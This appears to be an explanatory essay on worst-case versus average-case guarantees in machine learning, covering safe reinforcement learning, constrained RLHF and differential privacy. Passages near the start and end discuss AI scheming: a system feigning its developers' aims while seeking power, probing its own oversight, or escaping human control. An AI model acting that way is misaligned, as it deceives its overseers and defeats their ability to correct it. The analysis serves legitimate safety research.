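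Rahimi's strongest argument was that AI had become too important to society to be built by alchemy, though he wrote that alchemy is fine for a photo-sharing service. LeCun's point about history doesn't fully answer this, because a society can tolerate a badly understood invention only if it can survive the invention's early failures.

### From loose bounds to arguments about AI risk

If the best available bound on an error rate is 1,400%, the true rate could be 2% or 98%, and the bound gives no reason to expect either. Researchers who ignored such bounds and looked at test scores were right. It would be understandable if they also grew impatient with anyone who reasoned from the worst case.

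Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, extend this kind of distrust to AI risk. They reject an argument that training is likely to produce a schemer, an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. According to that argument, schemers could have many different ultimate goals, so there are more possible schemers than honest systems. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn, since far more networks fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. In one experiment, researchers found many networks with near-perfect training accuracy that did little better than a coin toss on new data, but ordinary training instead reached 98.5% accuracy on new data.

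We can infer little from the number of bad networks unless we also know which networks training tends to produce. Someone who had relied on the count would have been badly wrong about deep learning.

But rejecting a bad argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Engineers avoided overfitting partly by measuring it on a test set and discarding the methods that suffered from it, whereas nobody can measure a system's hidden aims as reliably.

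The good results also concern new cases from the same distribution as the training data, while safety arguments are often about what a system does when its situation changes. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right. The agent had learned the wrong aim, and no score on the original levels could have revealed it.

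The importance of a failure also depends on who chooses the cases. Nagarajan and Kolter's network was wrong on every point in a set of about 60,000, but this was harmless because random new points almost never resemble them. Someone with the training data could quickly generate them all, so these failures matter a great deal for security even though they don't affect an average score. Designers of an advanced AI system face something closer to this security problem if the system searches for weaknesses in its own oversight.

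Distrust of worst-case arguments is justified when someone concludes that a failure is likely because it is possible, without explaining what training favours, but not when they claim only that nobody has ruled the failure out.

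## Why does most safe reinforcement learning limit expected cost rather than the worst outcome?

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning try to keep an agent from doing harm, both while it learns by trial and error and afterwards. Most of them limit the average amount of harm rather than rule out the worst outcomes. Their reasons are largely practical, since an ordinary learning algorithm can estimate an average and reduce it.

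Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent picks an action, gets a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and the action. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

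A constrained MDP, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, also gives each step a cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the example of a robot arm that learns to assemble a product in a factory, where it could damage the plant or hurt the people working nearby. The problem is

maximize J(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is a limit that the designer picks.

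### Scratches and a fire

Suppose a warehouse allows its robot to cause $25 of damage a day on average. Under policy A, the robot scratches 25 boxes every day, at $1 each. Under policy B, the robot takes a shortcut past a heater. On 9,999 days out of 10,000 this causes no damage, and on the remaining day it starts a fire that costs $250,000.

Both policies have an expected cost of $25 a day, so both meet the limit exactly. If the shortcut lets the robot deliver even slightly more boxes, B is the better policy under this definition. B may look even better in testing, because a 1,000-day test has about a 90% chance of including no fire, and the developer would then measure a cost of zero.

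Treating the two as equal is sometimes reasonable. A company with 10,000 such warehouses would have about one fire a day and could budget for it. The limit also rules out risking a disaster if it is expensive enough. If the fire cost $2.5 million, B's expected cost would be $250 a day, ten times the limit. But someone has to estimate the disaster's cost and probability, which is largely guesswork for a catastrophe that has never happened.

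### Learning to stay within a limit

Lagrangian methods, the most common approach, turn the limit into a price. They look for the policy that maximizes

J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. The agent trains for a while on its reward minus λ times its cost. If its average cost is above d, the algorithm raises λ, and if the average is below d, it lowers λ, though never below zero. In Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, a theorem shows that under suitable conditions the constrained problem and its dual, which is a search over prices, have the same value. Neural networks come with no such assurance. And no price separates the two warehouse policies, because the penalty is λ times $25 for both.

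Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to respect the limit throughout training. It changes the policy in small steps, using data from the current policy to predict how each possible change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the best predicted reward among those predicted to stay within the limit. A small step is one whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. Achiam and colleagues proved that after an exact step of this kind

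J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action in any one state is expected to change future cost. With δ at 0.01, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the new policy could exceed the limit by 140. If the cost of a step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never breaks the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical. Even that update would limit only the expected cost, so it would allow the fire.

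### Safety Gym

OpenAI released a benchmark for these methods in November 2019. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its standard. They argued that with a single reward, designers have to guess how heavily to penalize danger. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

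Safety Gym has three simulated robots: a simple one that moves on a plane, a car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target, while avoiding things like fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty combine to make 18 environments with constraints.

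Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit in the experiments was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A robot that behaved safely in 39 episodes and unsafely at every step of the fortieth would meet that limit. By default, every unsafe step has the same cost, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the warehouse fire.

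The results below are averages over all 18 environments, on a scale where PPO, a standard algorithm that receives no information about costs, scores 1.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO (a similar algorithm) with a Lagrangian price | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the limit but lost two thirds to three quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but broke the limit in nearly every environment, which contradicted the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and think the new environments were harder. With Doggo, the Lagrangian methods earned at most about 5% of PPO's reward, so they had hardly learned to do the tasks safely. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that other settings might do better.

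OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without experiencing them. The algorithms in the benchmark can't do this, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with standard methods of this type must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. The simpler robots trained for ten million steps, so even an agent exactly at the limit throughout would have had 250,000 unsafe steps. That is acceptable for bumping into simulated vases, but nobody could learn to avoid a catastrophe this way outside a simulator.

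Some safety researchers also objected that constraints only move the problem from the reward function to the cost function, which a designer can get wrong just as easily. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn costs, like rewards, from human judgments, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" transfers between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. This is a good argument for keeping costs separate from rewards, but it doesn't settle whether the limit should apply to the average cost.

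### Limiting bad outcomes directly

Constrained MDPs can use other limits, and Ray and colleagues list several. A chance constraint limits the probability that total cost C reaches some threshold K:

P(C ≥ K) ≤ p

A CVaR constraint limits the average cost in the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) ≤ d

Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine learning researcher, is among those who have called for risk-sensitive objectives of this kind. Applied to the warehouse, with each day as one episode, the measures give:

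| Measure of damage | Policy A (scratches) | Policy B (fire) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per day | $25 | $25 |
| Chance of at least $1,000 in a day | 0% | 0.01% |
| CVaR, worst 1% of days | $25 | $2,500 |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% of days | $25 | $250,000 |

A chance constraint that tolerates a probability of 0.1% would allow B no matter how much the fire cost. CVaR does take that cost into account, and the difference between the policies' CVaRs grows as α gets smaller.

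A designer can also impose a limit in every state s:

E[c(s, a)] ≤ d for every s, with the action a drawn from the policy

If the robot passes the heater once a day, its expected cost at that moment is $25, compared with $1 when it scratches a box. A limit of $2 per step therefore allows A and excludes B. But this constraint still averages over the possible outcomes in each state, so if the same risk of fire were spread over 25 moments, each would have an expected cost of $1 and B would be allowed too.

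Robust MDPs address a different problem, errors in the model itself. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people usually have to estimate from limited data. They and, separately, Garud Iyengar developed methods that replace the single estimate with an uncertainty set 𝒫:

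maximize over π the smallest E[total reward under π and P] over all P in 𝒫

Nilim and El Ghaoui found that, with a finite number of states and actions, protecting against the worst transition probabilities in a set based on KL divergence takes practically no extra computing. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes how to choose the set from past observations so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence.

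Robust MDPs usually assume the worst probabilities separately in every state, which can make the agent very cautious. If the probability of each mishap can double, a run of ten mishaps can become 1,024 times as likely. Without this independence between states, solving robust MDPs is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to solve all of them.

### Risk and model errors as the same problem

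Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that CVaR is equivalent to robustness with a more limited adversary. The adversary can multiply the probability of each transition by a factor of its choice, as long as the results are still valid probabilities. Its budget η limits the product of these factors along every possible path:

δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ η

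The theorem states that

CVaR at level 1/η of the total cost = the highest expected total cost that this adversary can cause

In the warehouse, a budget of 100 lets the adversary raise the probability of the fire from 0.01% to 1%. The expected cost becomes $2,500, the same as CVaR over the worst 1% of days. If a fire required an oil spill and then a spark, the adversary could make each ten times as likely, but it couldn't multiply both probabilities by 100.

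The proof is short. The product of the factors gives each whole path a weight between 0 and η, and these weights average to 1. CVaR at level 1/η is already known to be the highest expected cost under any such weights, the same fact that made CVaR a form of distributionally robust optimization. (For exact equality in general, the adversary's factor at each step may have to depend on everything that has happened so far.)

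So a designer who minimizes CVaR to guard against bad luck also gets protection against an inaccurate model. But this adversary, like the one in a KL ball, can't add new events, so a fire with zero probability in the designer's model stays at zero for every η.

### Why the average became standard

Expected cost is much easier to work with because the expected total is the sum of each step's expected cost. The same algorithms can therefore handle both cost and reward. For a small MDP with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best constrained policy exactly, and under mild conditions that policy needs only the current state as input.

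This does not hold for CVaR. Whether another $100 of damage matters depends on whether today is already one of the bad days, so the best action can depend on past costs. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the standard step-by-step method for solving MDPs fails for this reason.

Chow and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding a running risk level to the state, but their proof that the algorithm was optimal was wrong. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the algorithm predicts a CVaR return of 100 for actions whose true value is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the error to a gap between the value the algorithm computes for a policy and the policy's actual CVaR. The theorem about the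 adversary's budget is unaffected because its proof doesn't use the algorithm.

Tail measures also need more data. With 1,000 episodes, the average uses all of them, but CVaR over the worst 1% uses only ten. Basing the CVaR estimate on 1,000 episodes would take 100,000 in total. If none of the original 1,000 episodes includes a fire, policy B's estimated CVaR is also zero. Changing the objective can't account for a disaster that is missing from the data unless someone adds it with a simulator or a model.

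Guarding against bad outcomes need not reduce reward much. Chow and colleagues had a simulated vehicle cross a grid of 3,312 squares with 80 obstacles, then moved about half of the obstacles by one square and ran each policy 400 times. The ordinary policy crashed in over 120 runs, while a policy trained on CVaR, the average over the worst 11% of outcomes, crashed in five. On successful runs, the average cost was 18.1 for the ordinary policy and 18.9 for the cautious one, a difference of 4%. These figures appear to discount later moves, so the cautious route was probably about a fifth longer. That still seems worthwhile for 96% fewer crashes, although computing the policies took about two hours even for this small grid.

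Benchmarks probably also encouraged researchers to limit expected cost. Safety Gym compares algorithms by average reward, average cost and the cost rate over training, and its experiments used three runs per environment. A method that prevented an accident in one episode out of a million would not score visibly better. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), for example, still uses CPO's expected-cost constraint.

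### Average harm in language models

In training on human preferences, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, for instance when someone asks for help with a crime. In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model r to score helpfulness and a separate cost model c to score harm. For prompts x and answers y, it solves

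maximize E[r(x, y)], subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ 0

with a Lagrangian price on cost and the usual KL penalty. This is a constrained MDP with the average taken over prompts and answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the separate scores but replaces the adjustable price with a fixed penalty.

Averaging causes an extra problem here because costs can be negative, so a very safe answer to one person can offset a harmful answer to someone else. If their costs are −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, and the model meets the limit although the second answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. One model they trained was already below the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training with the expected-cost limit didn't fix this.

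Peng and colleagues' alternative requires c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt in the data and every answer the model could give. They enforce this by penalizing the average of max(c, 0). Safe answers count as zero in this average, and it is zero only if there are no unsafe answers. In the same experiment, the number of unsafe answers fell. Peng and colleagues concede that finding a model that fully meets the stricter condition is "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)", and they say this is why earlier researchers settled for the average.

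Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address another weakness: a model may seem to meet the limit only because of a lucky sample. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts, trains the model under a stricter limit, and then uses the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's expected cost. If the bound exceeds the original limit, the method returns no model.

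With the confidence level at 90%, HC-RLHF returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so it only just supports the promised maximum of 10%. In a separate test with five limits, HC-RLHF met all of them and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each method had only one trial per limit. The guarantee assumes that prompts stay the same after release. It also defines an unsafe model as one whose average cost is too high, so it gives more confidence in the average without limiting the tail.

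### Tail limits for language models

Some of the same researchers then changed the quantity itself. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of the model before safety training. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of answers doesn't exceed. Their method, RAD, requires

∫ w(q) · max(Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement and w says how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights treat all answers alike, and putting all the weight on the most harmful ones corresponds to CVaR. The formula adds up improvements and leaves out any part of the distribution that got worse, so meeting the target doesn't by itself guarantee a lower CVaR. The researchers say that the worsening typically comes close to zero by the end of training.

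RAD was tested on a model with three billion weights, and the cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe. A second language model compared each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Comparisons that neither side won were ties.

| Training | Safe answers | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
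| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

With CVaR weights, the share of unsafe answers fell from 7% to 3%. The average cost was slightly higher than with Safe RLHF and the answers were less helpful, roughly as expected from a method that concentrates on the worst answers. Exponential weights, which rise smoothly towards the tail, gave nearly the same safety with no clear loss of helpfulness. With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so the benefit seems to come from emphasizing the tail. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's advantage was smaller than the variation between its three training runs.

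Other work applies CVaR to each prompt separately. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Chaudhary and colleagues for raising the average reward of the worst fraction α of a model's possible answers to a prompt, so that good answers can't make up for bad ones.

Unsafe answers at a rate of 3% are still far too common to count as rare catastrophes, and the experiments provide little evidence about failures that happen once in a million answers. The tail also contains only the answers that the cost model scores as worst, so no choice of weights protects against a dangerous answer that the model rates as harmless.

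## Why did machine learning accept a worst-case definition of privacy?

Most researchers in safe reinforcement learning settled for limits on average harm, but researchers who study how to publish statistics or train models on private data chose a worst-case definition. Their standard definition, differential privacy, has to hold for every person in every possible data set. Ohrimenko, in *Data Privacy*, calls the field "the land where average cases don't exist". Machine learning researchers mostly use this definition for privacy too, although they judge almost everything else by average scores.

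### The definition

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006. Call two data sets neighbours if one of them is the other plus one more person's data. A randomized algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If ε is 0.1, one person's participation can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely.

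The four questions about a worst-case claim have unusually clear answers here. The worst case covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every output. The adversary is anyone who sees the output, even someone with unlimited computing power who knows everything about everybody else in the data. The budget restricts the algorithm rather than the adversary. Whatever attackers already know, seeing the output can't raise their odds that a particular person is in the data by more than a factor of e^ε.

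This doesn't protect people from everything a study might reveal. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016, an updated version of the 2006 paper) gives the example of an attacker who knows that Alice smokes. If a study finds that smoking is strongly linked to lung disease, the attacker will conclude that Alice is at high risk. But the attacker would almost certainly have drawn the same conclusion even if Alice had stayed out of the study.

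### Randomized response

Survey researchers had a method that meets the definition decades before anyone wrote the definition down. To find out how many people have cheated on their taxes, a researcher asks each person to toss a coin in secret. If the coin lands tails, the person answers truthfully. If it lands heads, the person tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

Each person then gives the true answer with probability 3/4. A cheat says "yes" 75% of the time and an honest taxpayer 25% of the time, a ratio of 3, and the ratio is reversed for "no". So e^ε is 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that someone cheated, a "yes" raises that to at most 75%. If the investigator starts at 10%, a "yes" raises the estimate to 25%.

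The researcher can still estimate the share of cheats, p, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% of people say "yes", the estimate is 30%. The noise makes this estimate less precise, so the researcher would need about 4.6 times as many people to match a survey in which everyone told the truth.

### Why weaker definitions failed

An older approach was to remove names and blur the details that an attacker might look up. Under k-anonymity, at least k people in the published data must share each combination of identifying details, such as age, sex and postcode. The publisher has to decide in advance which details an attacker could know.

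The data from Netflix's prize contest showed why that is hard. Narayanan and Shmatikov's *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008) studied the contest's ratings from 500,000 subscribers, about an eighth of Netflix's customers. An attacker needed to know only two to eight of a person's ratings to find that person's record, even if the dates were off by two weeks and some of the ratings were wrong. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the data with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, identified the records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences.

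For the vast majority of subscribers, the data contained no other similar record, so a combination of film ratings could identify someone even though no single rating could. Blurring the ratings enough to prevent this would have made the data useless for the contest.

Another way to weaken differential privacy is to average over likely data sets and attackers. *Differential privacy from axioms* (Blanc, Pires and Pitassi, 2025) cites several attempts to do this, and calls an attacker who knows all but one record seemingly unrealistic. Dwork and colleagues rejected average measures of privacy because they allow rare but serious breaches.

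Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, make a more detailed case. Statisticians often assume that data follow a bell curve, and their estimates are usually still good if the assumption is slightly wrong. But when the same assumption is part of a privacy guarantee, it becomes an assumption about what the attacker knows. Suppose someone publishes that the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who tested positive for Covid is over a billion dollars. Readers will suspect that Jeff Bezos is ill, and unlike a bad estimate, the leak can't be corrected later.

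Average-case privacy can fail even if the assumption about the data is exactly right. Suppose a data set has 100 people, each with 10,000 random features and one secret, all recorded as +1 or −1. An analyst may ask for a weighted sum of the correlations between features and secrets. An attacker who knows one person's features can use them as the weights. That person then adds +10,000 or −10,000 to the answer, depending on the secret, while everyone else's combined contribution varies randomly by about 1,000. Noise matched to the average case would be around 100, which is far too little to hide the secret, whereas noise matched to the worst case would be around 10,000, which is enough.

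Steinke and Ullman recommend making the privacy guarantee worst-case and using assumptions about the data only to predict accuracy. If the assumptions are wrong, the statistics will be less accurate than predicted, but the privacy guarantee will still hold.

### Noise and composition

The basic method is to add noise in proportion to a query's sensitivity, the most that one person can change its answer. For a query f with sensitivity Δ, the algorithm publishes

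f(D) + noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε

The Laplace distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls by the same factor with each equal step away from zero. Moving its centre by Δ therefore changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. One person can change a count by at most 1, so when ε is 1 the typical error is about 1, and it is below 3 in 95% of cases, regardless of population size.

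Under the composition rule, two releases with budgets of ε₁ and ε₂ together satisfy the definition with a budget of ε₁ + ε₂. Someone who asked for the same noisy count 100 times, with a budget of 1 each time, could average away most of the noise, and the total budget of 100 would reflect this. To release 100 different counts within a total budget of 1, the publisher can add 100 times as much noise to each. Later analysis of the outputs uses no more of the budget unless it goes back to the private data.

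Weaker definitions often lack such a rule. Steinke and Ullman describe an employer who learns that two employees have expensive medical conditions. That count alone identifies nobody. But if the employer also knows that the count was one before a certain person joined, the two individually harmless counts together reveal that this person has such a condition.

### Training a neural network privately

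A neural network's training involves thousands of updates, each of which uses private data. Martín Abadi and colleagues showed in 2016 how to make deep learning private in a practical way. Their version of stochastic gradient descent repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example separately, compute the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the loss on that example.
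3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
4. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and use the result to update the weights.

The third step, called clipping, ensures that one example, however strange, can change the sum by at most C, and the noise then hides that change.

Adding the budgets would be far too pessimistic here, since 10,000 updates with an ε of 0.01 each would total 100. Theorists therefore often use a slightly weaker definition, which adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. With δ at 0.00001, a standard theorem gives a total of about 6, because the privacy losses from different updates partly cancel. Abadi and colleagues calculated the total more precisely by accounting for the random choice of batches. With ε at 8, their networks reached 97% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training did better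 on both.

The privacy proof depends only on clipping and noise, not on what the network has learned. It therefore doesn't require a convex loss, an assumption about new data or an explanation of why deep learning works. Worst-case bounds on a network's error lacked this advantage and were usually vacuous.

### Adoption, and a ban

The first large public use of a variant of the definition was OnTheMap, a US Census Bureau tool that shows where people live and work. Google used randomized response to collect statistics from its Chrome browser in 2014, and Apple began using a related method in 2016 to learn, for example, which emoji are popular. In both companies' systems, the device adds noise before sending anything, so users don't have to trust the company with their raw data.

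The Census Bureau then adopted differential privacy for the 2020 Census. Federal law requires the bureau to keep people anonymous, and faster computers and commercial databases had made it easier to identify people from published tables. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, the worst-case guarantee let the bureau publish more detailed tables and be more open about how the privacy protection affected their accuracy.

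Early tests alarmed people who use the data to draw voting districts. The bureau eventually set the budget for that data at 19.61, of which 17.14 covered the records of persons, up from 12.2 in a trial release a few months earlier. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) recounts how Alabama officials sued to stop the method and the case was dropped. States across the country drew their districts with the noisy data. (The state totals that decide seats in Congress had no noise.)

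In 2025 NIST, the standards agency, published guidelines for judging claims of differential privacy. They tell readers to check ε and also what counts as one unit of data, whether the software is correct, and who can see the raw data.

The US government has since banned the method at the Census Bureau. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, forbids the bureau to add random noise to any statistical product. The bureau must publish coarser figures instead or, as a last resort, withhold them. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) cites concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

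A post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog objects that coarsening works for national figures but failed for small areas, which is why statisticians turned to noise. The ban also covers older methods such as swapping records between places, which the bureau had used since 1990, so the dispute is partly about noise in general. Still, it shows that specialists can accept a definition without persuading the officials who decide whether to use it.

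### What privacy costs a language model

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training used batches of about 518,000 sequences, because the noise added for privacy matters less when more examples share it.

The table compares it with Gemma 3, a Google model of similar size without the guarantee, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give the average FactScore, which measures how much of a model's writing is factually supported.

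| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| FactScore, writing about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| FactScore, writing about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. The large gap on trivia makes sense because many obscure facts appear in only a few documents, and the method limits what a model can learn from any one of them. Some of the difference may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe.

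In return, VaultGemma appears to memorize very little. The team gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it would continue with the next 50. It never reproduced them, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. If the passages were independent, the rule of three would put the memorization rate for such passages below about three in a million.

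### How researchers came to judge attacks

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For years, researchers scored these attacks by average accuracy. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2022 that average accuracy hides the risk to the people who are most exposed.

Suppose an attacker has 10,000 records from the training data and 10,000 that weren't in it, and tries to tell which are which. Attack A identifies 100 of the training records with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Its accuracy is 50.25%, yet 100 people have lost their privacy completely. Attack B is right 55% of the time about everyone but never certain about anyone. B has the higher average accuracy, although A is far more alarming.

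Carlini and colleagues proposed measuring how many training records an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only a small share of other records, such as 0.1%. Most earlier attacks did badly on this measure. For their own attack, they trained many models with and without a given record and checked which group the target model resembled. At low false positive rates, this attack was about ten times as powerful as earlier ones.

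This way of scoring also fits the definition. If a model is differentially private, every attack must satisfy

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Attack B has a true-positive rate of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45%, which shows only that ε is at least 0.2. Attack A finds 1% of the training records with no false positives. If its false-positive rate really is zero, δ must be at least 1%, whatever the value of ε.

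Auditors use the inequality to test software. They plant unusual records in the training data, attack the finished model, and calculate the smallest ε that could explain their success. An audit can show that a privacy claim is false but can't prove that it's true, because a better attack might exist. In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited a published private training program and found that it didn't provide the privacy its makers claimed. Audits used to require training a model many times, but in 2023 Thomas Steinke and colleagues showed that planting many records at once makes a single training run enough.

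More recently, researchers have tried to work out what the worst-case guarantee means for ordinary attackers. In *Beyond the Worst Case*, Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) note that the guarantee also covers attackers who know less than the worst case assumes, but that how much extra protection it gives against them is not yet well understood.

### Are the guarantees strong enough to matter?

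According to OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*, theorists often recommend an ε of about 1. Actual budgets can be much larger. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* mentions values of 2, 4 and 8 for individual features of an application, and cites a 2017 study of Apple's software on Macs. That study found that the features together could use up to 16 a day, and that Apple renewed the budget daily. The last column below shows how far an attacker's belief could rise from 50%, ignoring δ.

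| Use | One unit of data | ε | Belief could rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | One answer | 1.1 | 75% |
| VaultGemma | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | 2 | 88% |
| Apple, on Macs | One day of a user's data | Up to 16 | Over 99.9999% |
| 2020 Census district data | One person's record | 17.14 | Over 99.9999% |

An ε of 16 therefore gives an almost vacuous bound. Defenders reply that the bound applies to an attacker who already knows nearly everything. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, suggest that the worst-case guarantee may be overkill in practice, and they assume in the title that large values of ε do stop realistic attacks. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it relies on known attacks and assumptions about attackers, which the worst-case theorem was supposed to make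 unnecessary.

The choice of unit can also weaken a guarantee. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, but its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For something that appears in seven sequences, ε could be as high as 14. A phone number that appears on hundreds of web pages has almost no formal protection. The usual suggestion is to protect all of a user's data as one unit, which requires more noise. Developers would also need to know which data belong to whom, which is hard for text from the web.

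Privacy also reduces accuracy more for small groups. An error of 1 matters far more in a count of three people than in a count of 100,000. In training, clipping most affects examples with large gradients, which are often the unusual ones. According to the University of Washington lecture, hiding small groups' contributions is part of the design, and avoiding their exclusion is a very hard problem. But small groups can be worse off without noise. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told Michigan Public that without it, the bureau might not be able to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people.

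### The conditions that helped, and what AI safety lacked

From the start, differential privacy had a precise definition and simple algorithms that met it. Its parameter, ε, was also adjustable, so an organization that found a value of 1 too restrictive could choose 8 and keep the same theory. This made adoption easier but also produced the weak guarantees in the table. Public failures like the Netflix case discredited the alternatives, and confidentiality laws gave agencies a reason to adopt something better. We can't tell from one success which of these conditions were necessary.

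Between 2016 and 2022, worst-case AI safety lacked nearly all the conditions that led machine learning to accept a worst-case definition of privacy. It had no agreed definition of an aligned system, and so no parameter that developers could adjust. Researchers had proved theorems, such as Cohen and Hutter's for pessimistic agents, but they had no algorithm with a comparable guarantee that a company could add to its training code. Most of the public failures were small and occurred in games and simulations, and no law required developers to show that an advanced system would stay under human control.

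The lack of a definition and algorithms gave working researchers good reason to choose another problem, but the lack of failures and laws is much weaker evidence about the size of the danger. Netflix's mistake was useful to privacy researchers because other companies could learn from it, whereas after a permanent loss of human control, nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Steinke and Ullman's point that a leak can't be undone applies even more strongly to such a loss.

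Even with a good definition, safety would probably have been a harder problem than privacy, because a misaligned optimizer would itself be the algorithm that the guarantee is about. An attacker on a private data set sees only the output and can't change the algorithm that adds the noise.

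## What did the revival of robust statistics achieve, and why did safety-minded researchers join it?

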